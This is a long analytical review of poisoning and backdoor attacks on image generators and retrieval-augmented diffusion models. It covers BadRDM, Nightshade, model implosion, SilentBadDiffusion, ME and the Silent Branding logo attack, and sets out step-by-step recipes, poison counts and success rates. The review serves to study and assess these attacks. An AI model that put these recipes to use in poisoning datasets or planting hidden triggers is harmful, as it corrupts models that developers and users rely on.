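The ten target sentences also suit the method because they describe simple scenes with common subjects, such as a horse running on grass or a house by a lake, which Stable Diffusion v1.5 can draw well. A particular company's logo would be a much harder test. If a generator can't draw the target, generating more images will mostly produce more bad ones.

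Surrogate quality also explains only part of BadRDM's advantage over other attacks. The baselines aimed at BadRDM's own surrogates, and BadRDM beat them even when it used worse ones. On the text task, BadRDM had a success rate of 82.8% with the single paired picture, compared with 68.9% for the best baseline. On the class task, it reached 75.6% when aiming at the average of all pictures, compared with 62.1% for the best baseline. The training recipe evidently matters more than the surrogates.

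Good surrogates can also fail after reaching the generator, as they often did in the BadRDM tests in *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases*. Better surrogates may not help much when the generator follows the user's prompt more closely than the retrieved images.

### Averaging pictures that share errors

A simple calculation shows how much averaging could help in principle. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the papers. Suppose there is an ideal embedding μ for the attacker to aim at, and each surrogate misses it by some error:

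e_i = μ + error_i

Let σ be the typical size of one surrogate's error, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two surrogates. When ρ is 0 the errors are unrelated, and when ρ is 1 they are identical. The variance of the average of n surrogates is

(1/n²) · [ n·σ² + n(n − 1)·ρ·σ² ]

The first term in the brackets comes from the individual errors and the second from the pairs. Simplifying this and taking the square root gives the typical error of the average:

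σ_n = σ · √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n )

For four surrogates with independent errors, this is

√(0 + 1/4) = 0.50

so the error halves. If the correlation is 0.5, it becomes

√(0.5 + 0.5/4) = √0.625 ≈ 0.79

and the error falls by only about a fifth. The values for other cases, relative to the error of a single surrogate, are:

| Number of surrogates | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
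| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Averaging reduces only the part of the error that differs from picture to picture. If the errors of any two surrogates have a correlation of 0.5, averaging can't reduce the error below 0.71 times that of a single surrogate. Four surrogates achieve most of that reduction, and a thousand more would add little.

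Pictures from one generator are likely to share some errors because the same text encoder and weights encode the sentence and produce every picture. If Stable Diffusion usually produces tigers in daylight and facing the viewer, generating fifty tigers won't correct that. Selection could make the surrogates more alike, since it favors whatever features CLIP associates most strongly with the sentence. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the real figure could be quite different.

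An error shared by all the surrogates matters when it affects something the attacker wants in the image. If the attacker only wants a tiger in a forest, the attack loses nothing when all four tigers face the viewer, but it would suffer if the generator kept leaving out the forest.

The calculation also helps explain the tray result. If the errors of 1,300 pictures were independent, their average would have an error about 3% as large as a single picture's, and aiming at it should have worked extremely well. It worked worst of the three options, so most of the error must have been common to the category's pictures. Selecting better pictures can reduce this shared error in a way that adding more of the same can't.

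### Evidence from attacks on image classifiers

Researchers who poison image classifiers face a similar choice. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) study clean-label attacks and call the attacker's starting picture a base sample. In the example of prompts for dogs that produce cats, the base sample corresponds to the dog photograph that the attacker alters, not to the surrogate.

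Most earlier attacks used random clean pictures as base samples, but one, Sleeper Agent, selected pictures with a large gradient, meaning those that would change a classifier's weights the most during training. This is nearly the opposite of BadRDM's minimum-entropy selection. When a classifier is both certain and correct, its training error and gradient are close to zero, so the pictures BadRDM selects would usually be poor base samples for Sleeper Agent. Which pictures work best therefore depends on the attack, since BadRDM needs pictures that mark a clear location in embedding space, while Sleeper Agent needs pictures that alter a model during training.

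Souri and colleagues generate base samples instead of searching for them:

1. A diffusion model generates pictures of the category that the label will name. At each step of noise removal, the attacker steers the picture towards what a classifier recognises as that category and, much more weakly, towards being effective poison.
2. An existing poisoning attack adds its usual slight changes to the pixels.
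3. The attacker scores the finished pictures, keeps the most effective ones and discards the rest.

An image counts as effective if training on it would push the classifier's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the mistake the attacker wants. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two gradients, so lower is better.

The method clearly outperformed the strongest earlier attack in each of these comparisons. CIFAR-10 is a set of 50,000 very small training images in ten categories.

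| Goal and dataset | Poison count | Earlier attack | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassify one chosen picture, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 20% | 70% |
| Misclassify one chosen picture, ImageNet | 100 | 20% | 80% |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 29.1% | 47.7% |
| Backdoor, ImageNet | 100 | 3.5% | 14.0% |

Each rate is an average over ten randomly chosen pairs of a target and a poison category, so the first row reflects seven successes against two. That would be weak evidence on its own, but the new base samples also improved other attacks. With 200 poisoned pictures on CIFAR-10, they raised the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 20% to 60% and that of Poison Frogs from 10% to 30%.

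Several things changed at once, as in BadRDM's comparison of one picture with four. The new base samples were synthetic, and the attacker had steered them towards the poisoning objective and kept only the best of a larger batch. These comparisons support the claim that base samples matter, but they don't show how much of the gain came from steering and how much from discarding weaker pictures.

Souri and colleagues also checked whether the generated pictures still matched their labels. Human annotators correctly labelled 96.8% of 500 generated base samples and 93% of 500 real CIFAR-10 pictures. Steering a picture towards what a classifier recognises may make it slightly more typical than a real photograph. That would fit the finding that BadRDM did better with one generated picture than with one paired picture. But CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide and often hard to make out, so they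 are a low standard for comparison.

The advantage shrinks when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture. The attacker tailors the pictures to a surrogate model, here a ResNet-18 classifier. With 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, the attack succeeded 70% of the time when the victim also used ResNet-18 and 37.5% when the victim used the larger ResNet-34. The earlier attack succeeded 20% of the time in both cases. Minimum-entropy selection and generative augmentation don't tailor pictures in this way, since they are used only to obtain clear examples of the target.

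Guided diffusion also requires a lot of data and computation, as Souri and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker needs a diffusion model trained on the victim's kind of data, and training one requires all or much of the training set. Guided generation takes more computation than ordinary generation, and the attacker produces far more poison than the attack uses. Souri and colleagues ran everything on a single NVIDIA RTX A5000 graphics card, but that excludes the most demanding step, training the diffusion models, which other researchers had already done.

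They suggest that an attacker might replace the specialised model with a general text-to-image model and suitable prompts. Generative augmentation in BadRDM uses a general model, but for an easier task. The generated images only have to show the target clearly, because the attacker trains the retriever to find them.

*Vis-Poison* (2026), a more recent attack, also relies on general-purpose models. It targets systems that answer questions with the help of retrieved pictures. A multimodal model compares an existing picture with the answer the attacker wants and writes an editing instruction for an image editor to carry out. Another multimodal model checks whether the edited picture supports the false answer, and the attacker discards those that fail. This test is more direct than entropy or closeness to a sentence, which measure only how typical a picture looks. But like them, it selects pictures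 that work on the attacker's own model, and they may not work if the victim uses a different one.

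## How are images made that replace one concept with another during training?

An attacker who supplies the retriever can train it to find a few good surrogates, but one who can only post captioned pictures online must make pictures that change what a model learns when somebody else trains on them. The best-known way to make such pictures is Nightshade, which Shan and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They suggested that artists could use it against companies that scrape their work without permission. Their paper describes a simple attack and an optimised one.

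### Cats with dog captions

The simple attack is dirty-label poisoning. The attacker takes unaltered pictures of a destination concept, such as "cat", gives them captions that mention a targeted concept, such as "dog", and publishes the pairs.

Shan and colleagues tested this on four models. They trained one from scratch on a million image-text pairs from Conceptual Captions, a public web dataset. The other three were existing models: Stable Diffusion 2, DeepFloyd and SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model from 2023. They trained each of these further on 100,000 clean pairs plus the poison. They attacked 121 concepts, 91 of them everyday objects and 30 art styles. They scored the output with a CLIP classifier and also had 185 online participants each rate how accurately 20 pictures matched their prompts.

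For the model trained from scratch, 500 mislabelled pictures per concept gave an 82% success rate. With 1,000, the rate rose to 98% when judged by human raters and 92% when measured with CLIP. The three existing models were harder to corrupt, requiring 750 pictures for a success rate of about 85% and 1,000 to pass 90%.

### Why hundreds of pictures can be enough

Shan and colleagues attribute this to concept sparsity, meaning that only a small part of a huge dataset concerns any one concept. The earlier figure of 0.04% for most concepts covers only captions that contain the word itself. A model also learns about a concept from captions with related words, so the researchers counted those too. Even then, more than 92% of concepts were each linked to less than 0.2% of the images in LAION-Aesthetic.

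That is still up to 1.2 million pictures, which seems far too many for 750 to overcome. But the existing models had finished learning from those pictures before the attack began. During the attack, the poison competed directly only with the clean pictures in the new training set. If that set had roughly the same mix as the original data, where an average target had 986,000 related samples, the number is easy to estimate:

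986,000 / 600,000,000 ≈ 0.16%

0.16% × 100,000 ≈ 160

So 750 mislabelled pictures would have outnumbered the related clean ones by almost five to one. This estimate is rough, because the new set may have had a different share of related pictures and SDXL's original training data isn't public. The earlier training also matters, since it set the weights that the poison has to change. But the estimate suggests the attack depends heavily on how much clean data the developer adds at the same time. If an update had 10 million clean pairs and the same share of related pictures, it would contain about 16,000 related clean pictures alongside the 750 mislabelled ones.

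### Hiding the cat in a photograph of a dog

The optimised attack aims to reduce the number of samples and to make each one look innocent. The attacker prepares the samples in three steps:

1. From a collection of captioned pictures, the attacker selects captions whose text embeddings lie close to the word "dog", and keeps the real photographs that belong to them.
2. The attacker asks an image generator for plain pictures of a cat. Shan and colleagues call these anchor images. They are the surrogates, and they serve only as reference points.
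3. The attacker alters each dog photograph slightly, until an image encoder represents it much as it represents one of the cats.

The third step solves this problem for each photograph:

minimise D( F(x + δ), F(x_a) ) over δ, subject to LPIPS(x + δ, x) < p

Here x is the dog photograph, δ is the change to its pixels and x_a is the generated cat. F is the image encoder, which turns a picture into a set of features, and D is the distance between two such sets. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two pictures look to a person, and p is the largest difference the attacker will accept, which Shan and colleagues set to 0.07. They enforce this limit with a penalty that is zero up to p and grows above it.

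The altered dog photograph keeps its accurate caption, so the pair looks correct to a person. But the model trains on the encoder's compressed version of the photograph, which now resembles that of a cat photograph, so it is in effect training on another cat image with a dog caption.

The encoder is convenient to attack because it stays fixed while the rest of the model learns. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that all the Stable Diffusion 1 models share one encoder, and that the Stable Diffusion 2 models kept it. SDXL uses the same encoder design with newly trained weights. An attacker with a copy of the right encoder can therefore check what the victim's model will receive before publishing any images. An attacker with the wrong encoder can't be sure that the changes made to an image will carry over to the victim's model.

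Making one poisoned picture took Shan and colleagues an average of 94 seconds on an NVIDIA Titan RTX graphics card. At that speed, 50 pictures take about 78 minutes.

### Why the reference pictures should agree

Shan and colleagues prefer generated images of cats to real photographs as references because real photographs vary so much. One might show a kitten asleep in a basket, another a black cat on a wall at night. Poisoned images that imitate such different references push the model's weights in different directions, so their effects partly cancel out. A generator given the same plain prompt many times tends to produce cats that look alike, which makes the changes to the weights more consistent. Choosing captions close to the word "dog" is also meant to concentrate the effect, in this case on one region of the text embedding space.

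A simplified calculation, which isn't from the paper, illustrates the benefit. Suppose every poisoned sample pushes the weights equally hard, and let a be the cosine of the angle between its push and the direction that turns dogs into cats. The useful push from n samples is n · a. With consistent references a might be 0.8, and with varied ones 0.3:

50 × 0.8 = 40

133 × 0.3 ≈ 40

The attacker with varied references needs more than twice as many samples for the same effect.

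Similarity is useful in Nightshade because it keeps the training signal consistent, whereas in BadRDM, similarity between surrogates limited how much averaging could help, because the pictures shared their errors.

The closest thing to a test of this idea is a comparison between Nightshade and Glaze, an earlier tool from the same research group. Glaze also alters pictures within a visibility limit, but it is meant to stop models from imitating an artist's style. Its reference for each picture is the same picture redrawn in another style, so the references differ from one another as much as the originals do. On SDXL, an attack with Glaze-style changes needed 800 samples, compared with 50 for Nightshade.

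A sixteenfold difference is large and fits the argument, but it doesn't isolate the effect of consistent references. Glaze's references were only meant to change an image's style, so a restyled picture of a dog still shows a dog. Part of the difference may come from using Glaze to replace a subject instead. A cleaner test would keep the rest of Nightshade the same and replace the generated cat images with ordinary cat photographs.

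### How many optimised samples SDXL needed

For SDXL, the dirty-label attack needed hundreds of pictures per concept, while 50 optimised pictures were enough to corrupt one. The success rate under the CLIP classifier was 85% with 100 optimised pictures and 96% with 200. Fifty is fewer than the 160 related clean pictures I estimated, so each optimised picture must affect the model more than a typical clean one does.

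A cat hidden in a dog photograph only approximates the features of a cat image, because the visibility limit stops the optimisation before the features fully match. Ding and colleagues found that clean-label poison had to target more concepts than dirty-label poison to do the same overall damage to a model. This suggests that disguise weakens poison, although they measured overall damage rather than the number of samples per concept.

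Nightshade is probably efficient because it uses consistent references and well-chosen captions, though disguising the images probably makes it somewhat less so. If so, an attacker who doesn't mind visible mislabelling could attach the selected dog captions directly to the generated cats, and might need even fewer than 50. However, simple caption checks can catch such pairs.

These success rates measure how well the attack stops the prompt "dog" from producing dogs, and only indirectly how well it produces cats. Stopping dogs is enough for an artist who wants to deter scraping. Someone who needs a specific output, such as a particular product, would have to meet a stricter test and might need more samples.

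### Damage to related concepts

A model that learns the wrong thing about "dog" also draws puppies and wolves badly. The text encoder gives related words similar embeddings, and a network that responds differently to one embedding will usually respond differently to those nearby. Shan and colleagues measured this on SDXL by grouping other concepts according to the distance between their text embeddings and that of the poisoned concept:

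| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Success, 100 samples | Success, 200 samples | Success, 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The rate in the last row is no higher than the failure rate of clean models, which reaches 8% under the same classifier. The damage is therefore severe for about 18 neighbouring concepts, moderate for another 50 or so, and not measurable for the other 1,900.

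Poisoning one concept can also damage related concepts that aren't synonyms. For example, poisoning "fantasy art" also damaged "dragon" and the name of Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy illustrator. This makes the poison harder for users to avoid by choosing a slightly different word, but also easier to notice.

The second effect is a problem for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied such an attacker, who wants a harmless prompt about a cat to produce a hateful meme while everything else looks normal. This attacker has much more power than the one in Nightshade because they run the fine-tuning and then hand over the finished model.

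The attack by Wu and colleagues uses real pictures as surrogates. The attacker starts with one meme and searches a collection of forum images for variants, keeping those with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.9 under BLIP, a vision-language model comparable to CLIP. Every variant gets the same caption. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 of these image-caption pairs, with 40 passes through each set.

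Twenty poisoned samples were enough for the attack to work on all four memes tested, and five were enough for some. But prompts about dogs, trucks and airplanes also began to produce pictures that resembled the meme. For one meme, 20 samples worsened the FID on ordinary captions from 40.4 to 91.9, a change that a careful buyer of the model would probably notice.

To find out which prompts the attack harms most, Wu and colleagues used the clean model to generate 100 images of each concept, then computed the average similarity between each concept's images and the targeted concept's. Trucks were the least similar to cats, but still scored 60%. In every case, the attack did more harm to concepts that were more similar to the target, though they tested only four concepts against two targets.

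Both studies find that poisoning one concept does more damage to similar concepts, whether similarity is measured between word embeddings or between generated images. They differ on how far the damage spreads. Distant concepts were unharmed in Nightshade's experiments, but even trucks were affected in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The training data probably explains the difference. Nightshade mixed its poison with 100,000 clean pairs, so the model was still trained on correct images of other concepts. Wu and colleagues' basic attack fine-tuned the model on poisoned pairs alone.

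Their proposed fix supports this explanation. They added a single clean picture of a dog to the 20 poisoned samples, and the FID fell from 91.9 to 49.4. Prompts about dogs produced dogs again, and prompts about trucks and airplanes recovered too, but adding ten clean pictures of a cartoon car didn't improve the results for dogs. Clean data protects a concept best when it shows something similar, and a large, varied dataset contains something similar to almost any concept.

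They also found that an attacker needs fewer samples if the targeted concept already resembles the destination. With five samples and one of the memes, the output's average similarity to the meme was 49% when the targeted concept was "dog" and 85% when it described the meme's own subject. An average success rate across many randomly chosen pairs of concepts can hide such large differences.

These similarity scores don't measure how often the attack succeeds, and a difference that looks modest can separate a meme from an ordinary dog. After the clean dog picture restored normal dogs, the dog pictures' similarity to the meme had dropped by only about 11%. Wu and colleagues used no human raters, partly to avoid exposing people to the memes.

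### Poisoning many concepts at once

If each attack damages a neighbourhood of concepts, enough attacks should damage almost everything. Shan and colleagues tested this by poisoning many unrelated concepts in the same SDXL model. Its FID worsened from 15 to about 40 with 250 poisoned concepts and to 47 with 500, close to the score of about 49 that pure noise would get. The model could no longer draw most things, including concepts that nobody had attacked.

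Ding and colleagues, from the same research group, call this implosion and propose a theory to explain it. They treat the words in a model's vocabulary as one network of points and the images it can generate as another. Training has to match the two networks, using captioned pictures as examples of correct matches. This is fairly easy with clean data because words that are close together, such as "dog" and "wolf", match pictures that are also close together.

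Poisoned data breaks that pattern. If training pairs "dog" with pictures of cats, "wolf" with teapots and "bird" with chandeliers, the model must learn to produce very different pictures for words that are close in meaning. Ding and colleagues define a measure of how hard this matching is, called alignment difficulty, and prove that it increases with the number of poisoned concepts. They conjecture that beyond some level no practical model can learn the matching. The model would instead produce a compromise, such as a weighted average of incompatible pictures, which wouldn't depict anything recognizable.

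The proof covers only the first half of this argument. The second half, that real models collapse when the measure is high, is supported by experiments. Across several datasets and model designs, and in both training from scratch and fine-tuning, the measure was closely related to how badly the models performed. Models with unstable image encoders degraded more.

An attacker may need 50 samples to ruin one concept. Implosion, which ruins the whole model, would take 25,000 samples if the attacker poisoned 250 concepts with 100 samples each. That total is plausible for a large group of artists acting together, but much less plausible for one person.

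### Do the results hold for newer models?

Nightshade's original results all concern models from 2023 or earlier. A search of arXiv found no direct replication on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest result is in *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses Nightshade as a baseline for its own attack, Hydra. Its Nightshade results come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is older than SDXL.

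Their set-up also differs from Nightshade's. Eight attackers fine-tune the same model one after another, and each wants a trigger to replace certain concepts while prompts without the trigger still work. Human raters judged that Nightshade's method produced the intended concept 82% of the time with 50 pairs of concepts from LAION and 87% of the time with 500 pairs. As the number of pairs rose from 50 to 500, accuracy on prompts without a trigger fell from 83% to 59%, compared with 100% for the clean model.

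That decline resembles the early stages of implosion, but image quality changed little. FID was about 22 with both 50 and 500 pairs, close to the clean model's 18.7, whereas Shan and colleagues saw it triple. The triggers may explain the difference, because they leave the ordinary words partly intact.

The reported results may also contain mistakes. The results for another baseline, EvilEdit, are identical on all three test datasets. Nightshade's four accuracy and success figures for 50 pairs on COCO are identical to those of a stripped-down version of Hydra on LAION. At least one of these sets of numbers is probably a copying error, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

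Wang and colleagues tested Hydra on newer models. Human raters judged it successful 97% of the time on SDXL and 95% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Newer models can therefore still learn false associations from an attacker who controls the fine-tuning, but these results don't show whether a few dozen altered photographs on the web would have the same effect.

The old numbers may not carry over exactly to Stable Diffusion 3.5. It replaces the U-Net with a transformer and uses a different image encoder from earlier versions, so pictures optimised for the old encoder may lose much of their effect. An attacker could optimise for the new encoder, since its weights are public, but 50 samples may no longer be enough.

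*On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) explains that vision-language models now write many of the captions that developers train on. (The paper is from the Nightshade group in Chicago, and this Wu is not the one who studied memes.) If a developer discards the original captions, a cat picture posted with a dog caption gets a cat caption, and the simple attack fails. A Nightshade picture has a better chance, because a captioning model that identifies it as a dog will write "dog" and so create the false pairing. In this paper, the group attacks the captioning model instead, and its experiments include training SDXL and FLUX, a newer model with 12 billion parameters, on the mislabelled data.

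Researchers have also begun to combine triggers with disguised images like Nightshade's. Most earlier backdoor attacks used images that visibly did not match their captions. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) claims to be the first to install a backdoor in a text-to-image model using images that appear to match their captions.

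## How can one picture or logo supply a whole poisoned dataset?

An attacker who needs pictures of cats can make as many as the attack requires with an image generator. That doesn't work for a particular illustration or a new company's logo, because the generator wasn't trained on it. The attacker may have only one image of the target but need a hundred or more poisoned samples.

Publishing many copies of the same image makes the poison easy to remove. The copies have almost identical embeddings, so a developer who finds one can easily find and delete the rest, and automatic deduplication may remove them before anyone looks. Copies also work badly when the target is a logo, because a model trained on a hundred copies of a logo on a white background learns to draw it on a white background, not on a backpack or a mug.

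Researchers have therefore looked for ways to hide the repetition by keeping the target fixed and varying everything around it. Variety had a different purpose in BadRDM, where the target was a sentence that many pictures fit, and four generated pictures worked better than one existing picture.

### Cutting a picture into pieces

*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024; not the Wang behind Hydra) introduced an attack called SilentBadDiffusion. The attacker owns the copyright in a picture and wants a company's model to reproduce it, so that the attacker can sue the company. The model has never trained on the picture and the attacker has no control over the training, so the attacker must teach the model the picture without publishing anything that closely resembles it.

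Suppose the picture shows a cat in a red hat on a blue sofa. The attacker prepares the poison as follows:

1. GPT-4V, a model that handles both images and text, lists the main elements of the picture and describes each in a few words.
2. Two vision models locate each element and cut it out along its outline.
3. GPT-4 writes captions for new scenes, each of which includes the description of one element.
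4. An inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of a picture, paints the new scene around the element. The red hat might end up on a snowman.
5. A copy detector compares the new picture with the original. If they are too similar, the attacker generates the new picture again.

Each caption fits its picture, so a filter that looks for mismatches has little to detect. After training, a prompt that describes all the elements together triggers the model to combine them into something close to the original. The inpainting presumably leaves each element where it was in the frame, which would help the model place it correctly.

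The copy detector, SSCD, computes embeddings that are similar when one picture copies another. If F is the cosine similarity between two of these embeddings, the attack has to satisfy two conditions:

F(x_gen, x_target) > 0.5

F(x_poison, x_target) < m − 0.02, for every poisoned picture

Here x_gen is a picture the trained model generates, and m is the highest similarity between the target and any clean picture in the dataset. Under the second condition, at least one clean picture must look more like the target than any poison picture does.

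Wang and colleagues took the 0.5 threshold from earlier research and called the share of pictures that score above it the copyright infringement rate. To support the threshold, they scored a pair of pictures from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The pair scored 0.47, so the picture in the lawsuit would not count as infringing, and the measure is better understood as a rate of close copying.

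### How often the model reassembled the picture

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each of 20 target pictures, then generated 100 pictures from each model with the trigger prompt. The targets came from the image service Midjourney and had about five elements each. The larger tests used an average of 118 poisoned pairs per target, or about 24 per element.

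With 10,000 clean pairs in the dataset, 15.67% of the generated pictures were close copies. Wang and colleagues also varied the number of clean and poisoned pairs:

| Poisoned pairs | Clean pairs | Poison rate | Close copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.17% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.67% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.87% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.62% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.73% |
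| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.13% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0% |

Success followed the poison rate more closely than the poison count. The attack did about as well with 36 poisoned pairs among 10,000 clean ones as with 118 among 30,000. A likely reason is that the elements are ordinary things such as hats and sofas, so a larger dataset contains more clean pictures that compete with the poison.

The paper's abstract highlights the result at a poison rate of 0.20%, where a little over one picture in a hundred was a close copy. That may be enough for an attacker who needs only one piece of evidence. If every target had the same 1.13% chance per picture, the probability of at least one copy in 100 attempts would be

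1 − (1 − 0.0113)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.68

But 1.13% is an average over 20 targets, so it could also come from one target with a rate of about 23% and 19 targets on which the attack never worked. In that case, most attackers would fail.

The training was also unusually favourable to the attacker. Each model made 100 passes through its dataset, so it trained on every poisoned pair 100 times. In a smaller experiment with a 10% poison rate, the first close copy of a Midjourney picture appeared after about 36 passes on average, even though Wang and colleagues checked nine pictures at every pass. A developer who makes only a few passes through a large dataset would probably be much harder to attack.

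An attacker can improve the attack by adding samples that train the model to combine elements. In what they call a few-shot test, Wang and colleagues split other, non-copyrighted pictures into elements and added three generated pictures for each element. At a 10% poison rate, adding samples from four such pictures raised the rate of close copying from 47.61% to 70.24% for Midjourney targets and from 32.85% to 64.29% for pictures of Pokémon characters. Using six pictures instead of four helped slightly more for Pokémon but not for Midjourney. With about five elements per picture, using four pictures requires the attacker to get roughly 60 extra samples into the dataset.

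The title's claim that stronger models are easier to attack comes from a comparison of five versions of Stable Diffusion. At a 10% poison rate, close copying of Midjourney pictures rose from 18.14% in version 1.1 to 47.61% in version 1.4, then fell to 45.47% in version 1.5. Wang and colleagues argue that a model that is better at combining several things in one picture is also better at reassembling a stolen one. This explanation is plausible and fits the few-shot test. But all five models share one design and differ mainly in how long they were trained, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether a newer design would be more vulnerable.

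### Putting more pieces into each picture

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, first repeated the original attack and then tried to improve it. They used two kinds of target from the earlier study and added two more. Style contains pictures that the FLUX model generated in six artistic styles, and DiffusionDB contains pictures that people generated with Stable Diffusion. The rates of close copying in the two studies were:

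| Targets and study | 5% poison | 10% poison | 15% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon, Wang and colleagues | 9.14% | 32.85% | 37.28% |
| Pokémon, Yang and colleagues | 6.60% | 14.55% | 16.15% |
| Midjourney, Wang and colleagues | 17.14% | 47.61% | 55.24% |
| Midjourney, Yang and colleagues | 20.75% | 29.83% | 36.48% |
| Style, Yang and colleagues | 11.57% | 16.66% | 16.78% |
| DiffusionDB, Yang and colleagues | 23.78% | 34.20% | 51.20% |

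The attack worked again, but at 10% and 15% it was clearly weaker on the targets that both studies used. Yang and colleagues ran only ten attacks per setting and used a different inpainting model and learning rate, any of which could explain the gap. DiffusionDB may have been the easiest because Stable Diffusion made its pictures and can readily draw similar ones.

Their improved attack, ME, puts two elements of the target into each poisoned picture instead of one. A variant puts in three but keeps only their high-frequency part, meaning edges and fine detail, so that the elements look less like the original. With 500 clean pictures and Midjourney targets, the rates of close copying were:

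| Poisoned pictures | One element each | Two elements each | Three elements, fine detail only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 38.30% | 67.82% | 60.67% |
| 59 | 15.35% | 84.33% | 69.26% |
| 36 | 13.94% | 54.40% | 45.37% |
| 6 | 0% | 0.23% | 12.73% |

Both new versions beat the original at every poison count. The 59 pictures with two elements each contained as many elements in total as 118 pictures with one, but success was more than twice as high with the two-element pictures. Pictures with two elements also show the model how parts of the target fit together, which the few-shot test suggests is the difficult thing to learn.

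The exact figures are less reliable. In both new versions, success rose when Yang and colleagues removed half of the poison, and by more than 16 percentage points with two elements. This rise has no obvious cause, so differences of this size may be noise. The 12.73% for six pictures is the most striking result, but those six were still more than 1% of a very small dataset.

Both papers support their claims of stealth with similarity scores and plots of image features rather than human review. The lack of human review matters most for the three-element version, because an object reduced to its edges might look odd to a person.

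### Inserting a logo into ordinary pictures

SilentBadDiffusion is meant to make a model reproduce one whole picture when the attacker gives the right prompt. A company that wants free advertising would instead want its logo to appear in other people's pictures without anyone asking for it. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that does this without a trigger.

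In an initial test, researchers fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, in various places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. The model then added the toy to pictures for unrelated prompts. If something appears in every training picture and no caption mentions it, the model can't link it to a particular word and learns it as a normal part of any picture.

To do the same with a logo, the attacker needs many pictures in which the logo looks as if it belongs. Jang and colleagues produced them automatically:

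1. They fine-tuned FLUX on a single image of the logo and used it to generate 20 to 30 pictures of the logo on objects such as backpacks.
2. They fine-tuned SDXL on those pictures, which gave them an editing model that can draw the logo.
3. They took an ordinary picture from the dataset, added a little noise and let the editing model remove it while prompting for the logo. After a few rounds, the logo tended to emerge somewhere it looked natural.
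4. A detector located the logo. They then returned to the original picture and repainted only that area, repeating this until the detector recognised the result.
5. They enlarged the area and repainted it lightly to sharpen the details.

If the logo repeatedly failed to blend in, they discarded the picture. Smooth scenes such as snowfields were especially difficult, so they favoured pictures with high image entropy, which measures visual complexity. (This is not the classifier entropy that BadRDM uses.)

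The main experiments used eight invented logos, which FLUX had generated. Jang and colleagues also tried six real logos that SDXL couldn't draw, but for these they collected pictures of the logos on merchandise. They therefore expanded a single image into a dataset only for the invented logos. A model may learn logos it generated more easily than logos designed by people.

Human reviewers had trouble spotting the edits. Each saw 25 poisoned pictures, all with the same logo, mixed with 25 originals, and knew that some might be manipulated. They flagged few of the poisoned pictures but easily noticed logos that Jang and colleagues had simply pasted on. GPT-4o rejected poisoned pictures only slightly more often than clean ones. It did much better when it examined several pictures together, because it could then detect the repeated logo that the attack relies on.

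### Why an attack without a trigger needs so much poison

Jang and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on either 3,000 Midjourney pictures or 78 tarot cards. They then generated pictures from new prompts that didn't mention a logo and used their detector to measure the logo inclusion rate, the share of pictures that contained the logo. For comparison, they tested two versions of the attack that used triggers on the Midjourney set. In one, a common phrase about image quality appeared only in the captions of poisoned pictures. In the other, they added the logo only to pictures of one everyday object.

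| Poison rate | No trigger, Midjourney | No trigger, tarot | Phrase as trigger | Object as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | – | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | – | – | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | – | – | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.50% | 14.25% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.63% | 21.25% | – | – |
| 100% | 45.00% | 39.68% | – | – |

With a trigger, poisoning 5% of the pictures worked about as well as poisoning all of them without one. A model learns to draw the logo about as often as it appears in training pictures whose captions resemble the prompt. Suppose the attacker poisons 150 of the 3,000 pictures. Without a trigger, an ordinary prompt resembles clean and poisoned captions alike, so the relevant share is

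150 / 3,000 = 5%

If a phrase appears only in the poisoned captions, the share for prompts that contain the phrase is

150 / 150 = 100%

Clean pictures hardly interfere with the poison when few of them show the targeted concept. Nightshade exploits this concept sparsity, but a trigger-free attack can't because it targets every prompt. On the Midjourney set, the trigger-free logo inclusion rate was 42% to 51% of the poison rate. If the same proportion held at a poison rate of 5%, the logo would appear in only about 2% of pictures.

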